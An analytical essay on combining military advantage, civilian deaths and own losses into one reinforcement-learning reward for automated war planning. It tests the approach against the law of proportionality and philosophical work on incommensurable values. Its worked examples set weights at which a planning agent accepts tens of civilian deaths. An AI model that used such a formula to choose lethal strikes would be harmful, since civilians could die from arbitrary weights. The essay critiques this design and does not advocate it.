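# Combining military advantage, civilian harm and own losses in one reward function

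## What it means to put advantage, civilian harm and own losses into one reward

A reward function for military planning gives every plan a single number so that a computer program can search for the plan with the highest number. In its simplest form, the function starts with the plan's expected military gain, then subtracts an amount for each civilian the plan will probably kill and another for each soldier the attacker will probably lose. People disagree about how much to subtract, and about whether subtracting these losses from military gain makes sense at all.

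Officers already compare plans without a formula. In Marine Corps University's *COA Eval Criteria*, a lesson from an American planning course, a fictional commander lists the grounds for choosing a course of action (COA), the military term for a candidate plan: tempo, risk, logistics, political and international considerations, effect on the enemy's centers of gravity, and potential friendly casualties. Civilian deaths are not listed separately. The commander assigns no weights to these factors and relies on "knowledge, expertise, experience, and judgment".

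A program needs something more explicit, and defence researchers are now designing such programs. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, call automated planning an essential element of future warfare. Park works at South Korea's defence ministry and Kim at its defence research agency.

### Agents, policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns how to act from numerical feedback. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard definitions. An agent is a program that interacts with an environment, either the real world or a simulator, by repeatedly taking an action and receiving an observation. Its policy is the rule that picks the action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to taking a given action in a given situation, and the agent's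 task is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The expected sum is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A single strike decision is the simplest case, with one action and one reward, while a campaign would be a long sequence of actions and rewards.

Giving each policy a single score puts all the policies in order and so identifies the best ones, as *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains. With three separate scores, if one plan gains more than another but also kills more civilians, neither ranks first until somebody adds a rule for combining the scores, called a scalarization. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a common approach, folding every goal into one additive reward. The wildfire agent in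 *Brittle by Design?* (2026) has such a reward, with equal weights on casualties, burnt area, its cost and emissions.

Many people in reinforcement learning think that using a single reward loses nothing important. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one numerical signal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton later added that such a signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", a claim that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out what conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without confirming or refuting it. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a single reward can encode only goals that rule out incommensurable values (values with no common unit) and incomparable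 options (neither is better, and they aren't equally good either). The hypothesis is therefore not much help here, because people dispute whether lives and military gains are incommensurable.

### The weighted sum and its exchange rates

Written out, the weighted sum is

R = M − c·H − s·L

M is the military advantage that the planners expect, H is the number of civilian deaths they expect, and L is the number of deaths they expect among their own forces. The weights c and s are fixed numbers that somebody chooses in advance. Each expected civilian death lowers a plan's score by as much as losing c units of military advantage would, and each expected death among their own forces lowers it by as much as losing s units would. The weight on M is set to 1, which doesn't affect how plans rank, since doubling all three weights would double every plan's score without changing their order.

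Consider four options against one enemy command post, with invented scores:

| Option | M | H | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large bomb | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 − 20c |
| B, a small bomb | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 − 10c |
| C, no attack | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, a ground raid | 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 − 2c − 5s |

The large bomb and the raid gain the same advantage, so M cancels when we compare them. The raid saves 18 civilians, but the attacker loses five soldiers. The raid scores higher than the bomb when 18c is greater than 5s, that is, when s/c is below 18/5, or 3.6.

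Saving one soldier raises R by s, and each additional civilian death lowers it by c, so that ratio, s/c, is the number of additional civilian deaths that cancels out saving one soldier. The program computes R for each of the four options and returns the option with the largest value. At a ratio of 2, the raid scores higher than the large bomb. At a ratio of 5, the bomb scores higher, because sparing five soldiers offsets 25 civilian deaths and the bomb adds only 18.

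The ratio alone doesn't determine what the agent does. With c = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the ratio is 5. The large bomb scores 8, the raid 7.3 and the small bomb 3, so the agent drops the large bomb. (The small bomb never ranks first, whatever the weights.) Multiplying both weights by ten leaves the ratio at 5, but every kind of attack then scores below zero, so the agent doesn't attack. This is because the multiplication changes a second exchange rate, 1/c, which is the number of civilian deaths the agent will accept for one unit of military advantage. At c = 0.1 that number is ten, so with no better option, the agent would bomb this command post at any expected toll under 100 civilians. An engineer who chose 0.1 because it seemed reasonable might not realize this.

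Research on self-driving cars offers some evidence that engineers do get surprised in this way, even specialists working on a problem where nearly everybody agrees about what is bad. Knox and colleagues took published reward functions for autonomous driving and worked out what trade-offs the weights implied. They could do this for nine papers, one of which dealt with a racing game, where nobody should expect real-world caution. Under seven of the nine reward functions, a car that crashes halfway to its destination scores higher than a car that never leaves its parking spot. For the other two, Knox and colleagues computed the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Under the stricter of the two, that rate is 2,000 times the crash rate of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. The drunk-driver figure is a rough estimate, but its error is far too small to explain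 a factor of 2,000.

How designers chose the weights probably explains a lot of it. The teams behind eight of the papers described their process to Knox and colleagues. All eight had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Hayes and colleagues call this kind of process "semi-blind" because the designer sees only how the agent behaves under the weights tried so far. Someone who tuned the planning agent until it chose the raid over the large bomb would know only that s/c had fallen below 3.6. Ratios of 0.5 and 3.5 lead to the same choice at this command post, but they would lead to different choices at some other target, quite possibly a real one.

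Adding up the scores also makes the agent's choices harder to question. With c = 0.1 and s = 0.5, an officer who wants to know why the bomb scored higher than the raid sees only a difference of 0.7. That figure comes from weighing 18 civilians at 0.1 each against five soldiers at 0.5 each, which the officer could dispute, for instance by doubting that the raid would cost five soldiers. Hayes and colleagues make the same complaint about a household robot that breaks a vase and can report only that swerving would have reduced its score by 3.451. A designer could fix much of this by recording the three components separately, though showing the officer the trade would not make it more acceptable.

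The formula also makes trade-offs about risk and about time, neither of which has its own weight. H and L are averages, so a certain 20 deaths and a one-in-five chance of 100 deaths lower R by the same amount, although many commanders would treat them differently. Learning agents also commonly multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one. With a factor of 0.99, an example from Murphy, a reward 15 steps away counts for 0.86 of its full value, so a civilian death 15 steps into a campaign would weigh 14 percent less than one at the start. Researchers discount mostly because it helps the learning algorithm, according to Knox and colleagues, who leave discounting out when they judge whether a reward matches what people want.

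### What a missing term does

Leaving a value out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues, using a phrase from an earlier paper by Amodei and colleagues, write that an omission "implicitly expresses indifference". If the designer leaves out own losses, s is 0, and the raid scores higher than the large bomb at any positive c, even if 500 soldiers are lost instead of five. If the designer leaves out civilian harm, c is 0, and the large bomb scores higher at any positive s, whether it kills 20 people or 20,000.

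The formula includes deaths but not injuries or the destruction of homes and hospitals. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome and not on the action that led to it, and R is a reward of this type. R falls by the same amount whether a raiding party shoots two civilians dead on purpose or a stray round kills them, although the law always forbids deliberate attacks on civilians.

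A designer can add more terms, but extra terms tend to overlap, and Knox and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice. Suppose the planners' estimate of M already accounts for a unit fighting less well next week after losing five soldiers. L then penalizes those five deaths a second time, so the total penalty for a soldier's death is higher than the s in the code. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that designers' true preferences are too complex to write down exactly, so in practice an agent always works from a proxy, which seems hard to deny when the preferences are about killing.

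### Measuring, trading and deciding

The proportionality rule in the law of war resembles the formula. It forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Guide to Humanitarian Law writes the rule as an inequality between expected civilian harm and expected military advantage, but notes that the two cannot be measured directly on a common scale. The inequality does not include the attacker's own losses.

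Own losses do come up when people try to apply the rule. In 2000 a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its final report lists several unresolved questions: what relative values to assign to military advantage and harm to civilians, what to include in the totals, over what time and area to count, and how far commanders must expose their own forces to danger to limit civilian casualties. Anyone who sets c and s has answered the questions about relative values and exposing soldiers.

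People who argue about such numbers often treat three separate questions as one: whether anyone can measure each of the values, whether the values trade off at a fixed rate, and who may set that rate.

M is the hardest term to measure because military advantage has no natural unit, whereas deaths can be counted, even if they are hard to predict. The 10 for the command post might be an officer's rating out of ten or an estimate of how many days the strike would delay an enemy offensive, and c means something different in each case.

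Even if better intelligence made every M, H and L exact, the values might not trade off at a fixed rate. A constant c means that the twentieth death subtracts as much as the first, and that the rate stays the same from one operation to the next. A person can accept every measurement and still reject this, either because they think the rate should vary or because they think no such rate exists. Data on people's choices won't settle the question. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes how a designer can infer a reward from people's choices between pairs of partial histories, so that nobody has to set the rate directly. A commander who picks the raid over the large bomb implies a ratio below 3.6, one who picks the bomb implies a ratio above it, and enough choices of this kind would narrow the ratio down. But this assumes that the commander was trading at a constant rate, and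 the fitting procedure can return a rate even if that assumption is false.

The question of who has the authority to set the ratio is separate from whether one ratio should apply everywhere. A parliament could enact a ratio of 2, and applying it everywhere might still be a mistake. The ICTY committee expected a human rights lawyer to weigh civilian harm against military advantage differently from an experienced combat commander, and doubted that commanders from different military traditions would always agree in close cases. It proposed the judgment of a "reasonable military commander" as the standard, and expected that in many cases such commanders would agree that the harm was clearly disproportionate. When a team tunes a reward by trial and error, however, whoever adjusts the weights makes the choice. Hayes and colleagues, discussing a government that manages a water reservoir, object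 that this puts "decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers".

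## What the law asks when it forbids excessive harm

States first wrote the proportionality rule into a treaty in 1977, with Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977). Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause incidental" civilian deaths or injuries, or damage to civilian objects, if the combined harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

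Article 57 then requires planners to "take all feasible precautions in the choice of means and methods of attack" to avoid incidental harm or at least minimize it (57(2)(a)(ii)). They must also "refrain from deciding to launch any attack" that would break the rule in Article 51 (57(2)(a)(iii)), and must cancel or suspend the attack if this becomes apparent only later (57(2)(b)). When several targets offer a "similar military advantage", planners must pick the one they expect to involve "the least danger to civilian lives and to civilian objects" (57(3)). Article 57 doesn't mention the attacker's own losses either, though lawyers argue about whether soldiers' safety counts as part of the military advantage.

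Israel and the United States haven't joined the Protocol, so it doesn't bind them as a treaty. Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed anything, and it also includes a proportionality rule. Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, reports general agreement that this rule exists but adds that it may not match the treaty rule exactly. Some lawyers think the customary rule also covers harm to protected people who aren't civilians. A speaker from the Israeli military at a Sanremo roundtable likewise accepted that custom requires certain precautions but noted disagreements about the rule's scope and phrasing (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2021).

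The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to break a narrower version of the rule. The crime requires that the attacker launch the attack intentionally, knowing that it will cause harm "clearly excessive in relation to the concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". The words "clearly" and "overall" are not in the Protocol. Arai (2015) remarks in *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* that "concrete and direct overall" may look like an oxymoron. The ICRC told the states negotiating the statute that "overall" could not change the existing law.

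About 20 officers, government lawyers and academics from 16 countries discussed both versions in Quebec in June 2016, at a meeting convened by the ICRC and Université Laval. Gisel summarizes the discussion in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, without naming the speakers. The experts agreed that the ordinary standard is "excessive" and that "clearly excessive" matters only for criminal law. This distinction would matter to anyone choosing c, the weight on civilian deaths. If a designer set c so that the agent refused only the attacks a criminal court would punish, the agent would still carry out attacks that were excessive but not clearly so, which are also unlawful.

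### What goes on each side of the comparison

"Expected" and "anticipated" both refer to what the attacker could foresee at the time from reasonably available information, so whether an attack was lawful doesn't depend on how it turned out. To that extent, the formula's use of expected values fits the law well. According to Gisel, some of the Quebec experts reasoned about probability in roughly the same way. They said that a 50 percent chance of finding an enemy commander in a building adds to the anticipated advantage, but less than the commander's confirmed presence would. They applied the same reasoning to the chance that civilians are inside.

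The resemblance ends when the probabilities get very small. M is an average, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 10,000 units counts as 10, the same as the certain destruction of the command post in the earlier example. One suggestion at Quebec was that a huge but extremely unlikely advantage should not count. A designer could follow this suggestion by ignoring gains below some probability, but the experts didn't say what that probability should be.

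Harm is incidental when it falls on civilians or civilian objects during an attack on a lawful target. Incidental harm includes more than the deaths counted in H. Gillard includes disease among injuries and sees no reason in principle to leave out mental harm, although it is hard to identify and measure. Knock-on effects can also count. If bombing a power station would cut the electricity to a hospital, planners have to consider what happens to the patients. A few of the Quebec experts would have let planners assume that somebody would soon repair the damage, but most thought this too speculative, because the attacker might fail to capture the area or might change its mind after the strike.

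The same experts generally held that every civilian life weighs the same, within one conflict and across conflicts. One suggested an exception for medical staff, which most of the others doubted. They valued buildings by their usefulness to civilians, so a school counts for more than a shop. They also agreed that a life counts for more than property, but disagreed about whether very serious property damage could ever outweigh a single death. Using a weighted sum means taking a side on that question, because if each shop has any positive weight, the loss of enough shops will outweigh a death.

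The advantage weighed against civilian harm has to be military. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol limits it to gaining ground and destroying or weakening enemy forces. A later manual on air and missile warfare counts any consequence that directly helps the attacker's operations or hinders the enemy's. Gisel reports that even on this broader reading, lawyers generally exclude political gains and damage to civilian morale, and one Quebec expert excluded forcing the enemy to negotiate.

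"Concrete" means the advantage is real, not just hoped for. The experts agreed that it must also be definable and quantifiable, which suggests that the law of war has some place for numbers. They disagreed more about "direct". One proposed that the advantage must follow from the attack in a single causal step. Several others rejected this because commanders look at the whole situation, and because they thought reducing the analysis to metrics misunderstood how armies fight.

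These limits make it risky to take M from a simulated war. An agent that gets its military reward only at the end, if its side wins, will learn to value a strike by how much it raises the chance of winning, whatever the reason. If blacking out a city demoralizes the population and leads the government to sue for peace, the blackout scores well, even though that effect doesn't count under the law. Some of the Quebec experts warned about a related mistake, weighing civilian harm against the advantage of victory itself, which makes almost any amount of harm seem acceptable.

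### One strike or a whole operation

Both totals also depend on what counts as the attack. Ten states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, declared on joining the Protocol that they would judge the advantage of "the attack as a whole" and not of its isolated parts. The standard example is the Allied bombing of the Pas de Calais in 1944. Destroying bridges and airfields there achieved little by itself, but it was worth far more as part of the landings because it helped persuade the Germans that the invasion would come there and not in Normandy.

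An expert at Quebec gave a more general reason for judging an operation as a whole. Destroying all of an enemy's aircraft, airfields and radars wins control of the air, which is worth much more than destroying some of them. M for the operation is therefore larger than the sum of the Ms for the separate strikes. A planning program could allow for this by scoring the operation as a unit.

It is less clear where the operation ends. One author cited by Gisel would count the advantage from the entire campaign, while the Quebec experts wanted a finite operation with defined limits. Prosecutors in the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, argued for judging each shelling and sniping incident separately, and the judges did so for at least one shelling. The ICRC holds that military advantage and civilian harm need the same scale, so a planner who counts the gains of a whole operation also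 has to count all its civilian casualties.

In the *Kupreškić* case, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) suggested that repeated attacks in the gray area between lawful and unlawful might be unlawful taken together. The ICTY committee that reviewed NATO's bombing denied that lawful attacks become a crime just by accumulating. It took the judgment to mean that all the civilian victims should be compared with the goals of the campaign.

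The weighted sum does not account for this concern. Suppose 30 strikes each gain 1 unit and kill nine civilians, with no own losses. With c at 0.1, each strike scores 0.1 and the series scores 3, although 270 civilians die. If every strike has a positive score, the total is positive too, however many strikes there are. A designer who shared the *Kupreškić* judges' worry would have to add a separate term or limit for it.

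### A ceiling on harm, with a separate duty below it

The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm is excessive. If the harm isn't excessive, the attack passes this particular test, but a commander can call off even a lawful strike without breaking the rule. Under the formula, however, "no attack" is an option with a score of 0, so it ranks below any option with a positive score.

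An attacker must take feasible precautions even when the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Suppose that an attack on a valuable target at five in the morning would kill one civilian, a night guard who goes home at six. One death may well not be excessive. But if the attacker could just as easily strike at seven, with the same military result, then striking at five breaches the duty to take feasible precautions. An attacker can also take every feasible precaution and still expect excessive harm. According to the foreword to Gisel's report, incidental harm is lawful only if the attacker takes feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive.

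A weighted sum gets the night guard right. The advantage is the same at both hours, so any positive c makes seven o'clock score higher. Problems start when the safer option gives up a little advantage. Imagine a choice between two targets:

| Target | M | H | R at c = 0.1, no own losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | 12 | 8.8 |
| Fuel depot | 9 | 4 | 8.6 |

The agent bombs the bridge. If 9 and 10 are similar military advantages, which is hard to deny with estimates this rough, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the depot and spare eight people. A larger c would fix this example, but any value of c lets a small gain in military advantage outweigh some number of lives. Article 57(3) forbids that trade when the advantages are similar.

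Neither duty requires a commander to maximize advantage minus harm, though the formula is partly compatible with both. An agent that attacks only when M is greater than c·H in effect applies a ceiling of M/c civilian deaths. But c also determines how hard the agent tries to avoid harm below that ceiling, and the law has separate tests for how much harm is allowed and how hard a commander must try to avoid it.

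In practice, armies also mix up the duties of precaution and proportionality. The Quebec experts noted that American planners take precautions first and assess proportionality at the end, while some European forces assess it early and repeat the assessment along the way. Some experts worried that the American order makes it easy to conclude that an attack is proportionate just because the planners have taken all feasible precautions. All agreed that the last step must be a proportionality assessment, partly because precautions can reduce the military advantage. For example, an attack moved to night because fewer civilians are around may also find fewer enemy fighters there.

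### The reasonable military commander

The Protocol doesn't define "excessive", so someone has to decide how much civilian harm is excessive. The ICTY committee left that decision to the reasonable military commander. The committee's examples are easy cases. Refugees knitting socks for soldiers doesn't justify bombing their camp, and a farmer plowing nearby doesn't make an ammunition dump immune from attack. The committee admitted that most cases are harder, since the comparison is often "between unlike quantities and values".

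The judges in the Galić trial used a similar standard, but the person they imagined didn't have to be a commander. They asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, who made reasonable use of the information at hand, could have foreseen excessive civilian casualties. They applied this test to the shelling of a football tournament with a crowd of about 200, including off-duty soldiers and many children, and found that the attacker would clearly have expected excessive harm.

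The ICRC's 1987 commentary relies on "common sense and good faith" and allows commanders a fairly broad margin of judgment, but it says the interests of civilians should prevail in cases of doubt. R doesn't contain this rule. It ranks a plan with a score of 0.01 above "no attack", just as it does a plan with a score of 8.

Critics object to letting soldiers set the standard. The German lawyer Michael Bothe found this unsatisfactory unless one defines the commander "in more civilian terms". At Quebec, one expert wanted to drop the military commander from the ordinary rule because the notion came from criminal law. Others wanted to keep it, since the person deciding is normally trained in military operations. The experts also disagreed about whether the standard is objective or subjective. Some distinguished a commander's personal guilt, which depends partly on what that commander knew and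 intended, from a state's breach of the rule, which can occur even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

Gillard calls "excessive" a "wide but not indeterminate standard", and the evidence from Quebec supports at least the claim that it is wide. Some participants had given the same hypothetical attack to different militaries and received radically different answers. The group also considered a strike expected to kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then leader of the Islamic State, along with two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and to damage a nearby school. One expert thought there was no straight answer. Most were comfortable with that because they thought the law could work while leaving commanders some room for judgment.

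Court decisions don't narrow the choice of c much. Israel's High Court of Justice said that shooting back at a sniper on a porch is proportionate even if a civilian is harmed, but that bombing the building from the air and harming scores of people is not. Suppose a designer fits c to this ruling, taking "scores" to mean 40 and counting everyone harmed as a death. If stopping the sniper is worth m units, any c between m/40 and m is consistent with the ruling, which is a 40-fold range.

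Other decisions are even less useful for inferring an exchange rate between civilian harm and military advantage, because the judges never worked out the advantage. In both the *Gotovina* and *Prlić* cases, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal found artillery attacks disproportionate, and appeals judges later faulted them for failing to assess the military advantage properly.

### Does judging case by case rule out fixed weights?

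One argument against the weighted sum is that it can't apply the law, because the law requires a judgment on all the circumstances of an attack, and fixed weights settle the outcome before anybody knows those circumstances.

The claim that the law requires a judgment on "all the circumstances" is nearly right, but it should cover only the legally relevant circumstances that the attacker could reasonably know about. An Israeli military manual says there is "no set formula" for weighing civilian damage against military benefit, and the ICTY committee thought it might be necessary to settle the relative values case by case. But the rule excludes many circumstances, including the justice of the war, its political benefits and, according to most of the Quebec experts, the prospect of later repairs.

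The claim about fixed weights is false as stated. Even with c fixed at 0.1, whether the agent bombs the command post depends on how many civilian deaths it expects there. The agent has to know the circumstances to estimate M, H and L. The weights only settle in advance how much each of these counts relative to the others.

The argument holds only if the law requires the exchange rate itself to change from case to case. The experts' views at Quebec only partly support this. According to Gisel, they agreed that context strongly affects military advantage, so destroying an identical tank can justify more incidental deaths in one conflict than in another. But they mostly held that a civilian death weighs the same everywhere. Letting M vary with context while keeping c fixed would fit both views.

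A designer can often account for context by changing either M or the weights. If a new situation doubles the military value of every plan, the designer can double M or halve both weights, and the plans will rank in the same order, because 2M − c·H − s·L is twice M − (c/2)·H − (s/2)·L. But changing M cannot change the ratio s/c, which is the number of civilian deaths that count as much as one soldier's death. If the law or a commander needs that ratio to differ between an ambush and a planned strike, fixed weights won't work. Valuing every civilian equally doesn't require a constant c either, since each further death might still count for more than the last.

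A designer can answer these points by letting the weights depend on context. Instead of one c, the program would have a fixed function that returns a value of c for each situation, based on facts such as the type of operation or the quality of the intelligence. The judgment would then be specific to the case, and a computer could still work it out. Similarly, a legislature writes an income tax schedule before it knows what anybody will earn, and the schedule still produces different bills for people in different circumstances.

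Some lawyers reply that this overlooks the kind of judgment the law requires. In their view, weighing harm against advantage is qualitative, because the two have no common measure, and it involves values, because the commander has to appreciate what it means to take a life. A statistical model compares each new case with patterns in its training data, so it never assesses the case on its own merits. It also lacks the experience and training that commanders share, which give "reasonable" much of its meaning.

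The qualitative part of this reply doesn't show that computation is impossible. Some armed forces already use a matrix that ranks advantage and harm as low, medium or high and treats low advantage with high harm as excessive. Experts at Quebec confirmed that others use figures, though nobody there thought that a table should replace the commander's decision. A computer can apply either kind of table. The worry about unfamiliar cases is serious for a model trained on a narrow set of past strikes. It is less serious for current language models, which can read a written account of a situation, including details that no designer listed in advance, and give reasons for a verdict. This ability doesn't make their verdicts good, but it lets researchers test how good they are.

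The part about values depends on whether the law governs how somebody reaches a decision or only what they decide. A program might reach the same verdicts as good commanders without valuing anything, and that would be enough if the law governs only the decision. The Galić standard can be read either way, because it depends on what a reasonable person could have expected but also requires reasonable use of information, which is partly about process.

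Another reply is that a person has to make the decision, however accurate the program is. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the Protocol also makes commanders responsible for their subordinates' compliance. These people can explain a decision, face discipline or go to prison, and a program can't answer for an attack in any of these ways.

This is a good reason to keep somebody responsible, but a weak objection to fixed weights. A commander could adopt a formula, know its weights, and answer for every attack that follows from it. Some legal scholars go further and read Article 57 as prescribing an analysis that a weapon system could one day complete without human judgment. And since the proportionality rule primarily binds states, a state would remain responsible even if no individual had made the final choice. The objection is stronger when the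 commander can't tell why one plan outscored another, because someone who sees only a difference of 0.7 can't defend the decision.

Even the original conclusion is too strong, because fixed weights can keep an agent below the ceiling. If c is 5, the agent attacks the command post only when it expects fewer than two civilian deaths, which is probably far stricter than the law. Armies already choose strict limits in advance. In Libya, NATO adopted a policy of "zero expectation" of civilian deaths or injuries and said this went beyond its legal obligations. But an agent with a high fixed weight would forgo many lawful attacks, and it might still not take every feasible precaution. Fixed weights can't be expected to match the legal limit in every case.

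The case-by-case argument succeeds only when it is about information. An attacker must make reasonable use of what it knows. Any formula written in advance, even one with varying weights, uses only the inputs its designers gave it, and sometimes the attacker will know something relevant that isn't among them. For example, a drone operator may have just seen a family run into the building next door but have no way to enter this into the program. Attacking because R is still positive would then ignore available information that might make the harm excessive. The argument allows a commander to use R as advice, provided that somebody checks what it has left out and has the authority to stop the attack, but it rules out choosing an attack by the highest score alone.

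## Whether the three values can share a scale

Even as advice, R is useful only if military advantage, civilian deaths and own losses belong on one scale. Many lawyers and philosophers say that these values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. It is a stronger claim that two plans are incomparable, meaning that nobody can rank them, even as equals. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the philosopher Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, recommends keeping them apart, because people can often rank options whose values have no common unit. For an army at war, destroying an enemy headquarters and breaking one window is plainly better than leaving the headquarters alone, though nobody could say how many units better.

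### Comparing the bomb with the raid

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a test for incomparability from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist judges neither to be better. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. If the person still judges neither the improved legal career nor the musical one to be better, the original careers weren't equally good.

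The large bomb and the raid from the earlier example are a good test case because they gain the same military advantage and differ only in who dies (20 civilians under the bomb, two civilians and five soldiers in the raid). Suppose a commander has thought hard about both plans and judges neither better, and the planners then find an aim point for the bomb that would spare a nearby shop. If the plans had been exactly equal, sparing the shop would make the bomb the better plan, yet most people who were undecided before would probably stay undecided. Sparing one of the 20 civilians is a harder case, because a life isn't a small improvement and someone could reasonably say that it should settle the matter.

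R can't reproduce this commander's judgments. The bomb and the raid score the same only when s/c is exactly 3.6, and at that ratio any improvement to the bomb plan that the formula counts puts it ahead. At every other ratio, one plan scores higher even before the improvement.

Perhaps one plan is better and the commander doesn't know which. John Broome and others argue that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate which option is better. Raz thought such options are incomparable. Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, besides better, worse and equally good. Options on a par are too different to be equally good, but people can still compare them, as they can compare Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity.

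Chang argues for parity in small steps. Applied to the command post, the argument would start with a bomb that kills 2,000 civilians, which is clearly worse than the raid and therefore comparable with it. The toll then falls by one death at a time until it reaches 20. Chang holds that such a small change in one respect can't make comparable options incomparable, so the bomb that kills 20 must also be comparable with the raid. Several philosophers have objected to this argument, which looks a lot like arguing that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains you remove one by one.

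On any of these views, a single ratio can be more precise than the judgments behind it, so a designer doesn't need to settle this debate. Suppose the commander can say only that a soldier's death counts for between two and five civilian deaths. If the bomb would kill more than 27 civilians, the raid is better at every ratio in that range, and if it would kill fewer than 12, the bomb is better at every ratio. Between 12 and 27, the better option depends on the ratio. A program with the ratio set to 3.5 would pick the raid over the bomb that kills 20, and its output wouldn't show that the commander had no view on which was better.

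Gaps in a ranking can also lead planners to a worse outcome. Suppose they start with a bomb that would kill 19 people and swap it for the raid, since neither is better. Later they swap the raid for the bomb that would kill 20, again because neither is better, and one more person dies than under the original plan. This is a reason to want a complete ranking. Broome replies that choosing the raid over the first bomb was also a decision against every worse bomb, so the planners should stick to that decision unless they are willing to disown it. A staff that keeps records of its decisions could follow this rule.

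### Putting a number on military advantage

To compare the large bomb or the raid with the small bomb or with no attack, the program also needs a value for M. Because M has no natural unit, an officer who rates the large bomb's advantage at 10 and the small bomb's at 4 may mean only that the first is greater. A rating of 9.5 for the small bomb would express the same order. But at c = 0.1 and s = 0.5, that rating raises the small bomb's score from 3 to 8.5, above the large bomb's 8, so the program switches to the small bomb even though the officer's judgment hasn't changed. A weighted sum needs a scale on which equal differences in rating represent equal differences in advantage, as degrees do for temperature.

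Even with a good unit, nobody could rate a target once and for all. Gisel reports that the Quebec experts pointed out that killing two enemy snipers is worth less if the soldiers under fire are inside an armored vehicle, and that killing an enemy leader is worth less if somebody can easily take over. They also discussed an enemy commander riding in a taxi with the driver and four other civilians. One expert thought that killing the commander might bring a large advantage in a conventional war but very little in a counterinsurgency, where the attack could hurt the attacker's own cause. In the scenario, civilian deaths make the population less willing to pass on information and drive some relatives to join the enemy. M would then depend partly on H, so the planners couldn't estimate the two separately.

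In all these cases, the advantage matters because of what it contributes to winning, which suggests measuring M as the change in the probability of winning. Differences in probability are meaningful, but somebody would still have to decide how many lives a one-point rise is worth. Armies also seem to be bad at estimating their probability of winning. The legal scholar Noll (2013), in *Analogy at War*, cites two 2011 articles by Jonathan Schroden and Stephen Downes-Martin, who had seen at first hand how American forces in Afghanistan assessed their own progress. Downes-Martin's list of faults in those assessments includes "overoptimism" and "junk arithmetic".

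Noll concludes that a commander can't know the advantage of a particular attack when the army can't tell what its campaign is achieving. This goes a bit too far, because an engineer can estimate that destroying a bridge will delay an enemy column by two days even if nobody knows who is winning. But converting that delay into an amount of advantage takes the kind of knowledge that the assessments in Afghanistan failed to provide.

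### Converting advantage into lives

Another proposal is to express advantage in lives from the start. If destroying the command post would end the war three days sooner, and the war kills 50 people a day, then M is 150 lives. One of the Quebec experts described a case that fits this approach naturally, an attack meant to stop the enemy from attacking civilians. Civilian lives are then on both sides of the comparison, and the expert thought that this removes the problem of comparing unlike things. Gisel adds that planners must still decide how to balance the lives against each other.

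For ordinary attacks the conversion is much less reliable, because estimating how much sooner an attack will end a war is probably as hard as estimating who will win it. A bigger problem is that the conversion leaves out what the war is about. If only lives count, a country under invasion could often save the most lives by surrendering on the first day, and an agent able to surrender would do so. Anyone who thinks the country should fight must believe that something besides lives is at stake, such as self-government.

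In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that all of a war's harms count against it, but only some of its benefits count in its favor, mainly those that belong to its just cause, such as stopping aggression. If a war ended a recession, that benefit couldn't help to justify the killing. On this view, the military advantage from a single attack matters morally because it helps to achieve the just cause, so destroying a bridge might count for a lot if the defenders do it but for nothing if the invaders do.

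Following Hurka would mean setting military advantage (M) to zero for an army without a just cause. The law of war applies the same rule to both sides, so a designer can't follow both Hurka and the law. No defence ministry is likely to order M set to zero for its own army. Hurka's account also limits what M may include without supplying a unit for it, so it doesn't show how to express the value of stopping an invasion as a number of lives.

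### Noll's third element

Noll's main argument is that relating civilian losses to military advantage requires a third element to which both relate, just as comparing two weights requires a scale. Lawyers write at length about what belongs on each side and say almost nothing about this third element. Noll gives the example of Michael Schmitt, a leading American writer on the law of war, who says the rule is the one fighters find hardest to apply because it involves dissimilar values, and then explains its details anyway.

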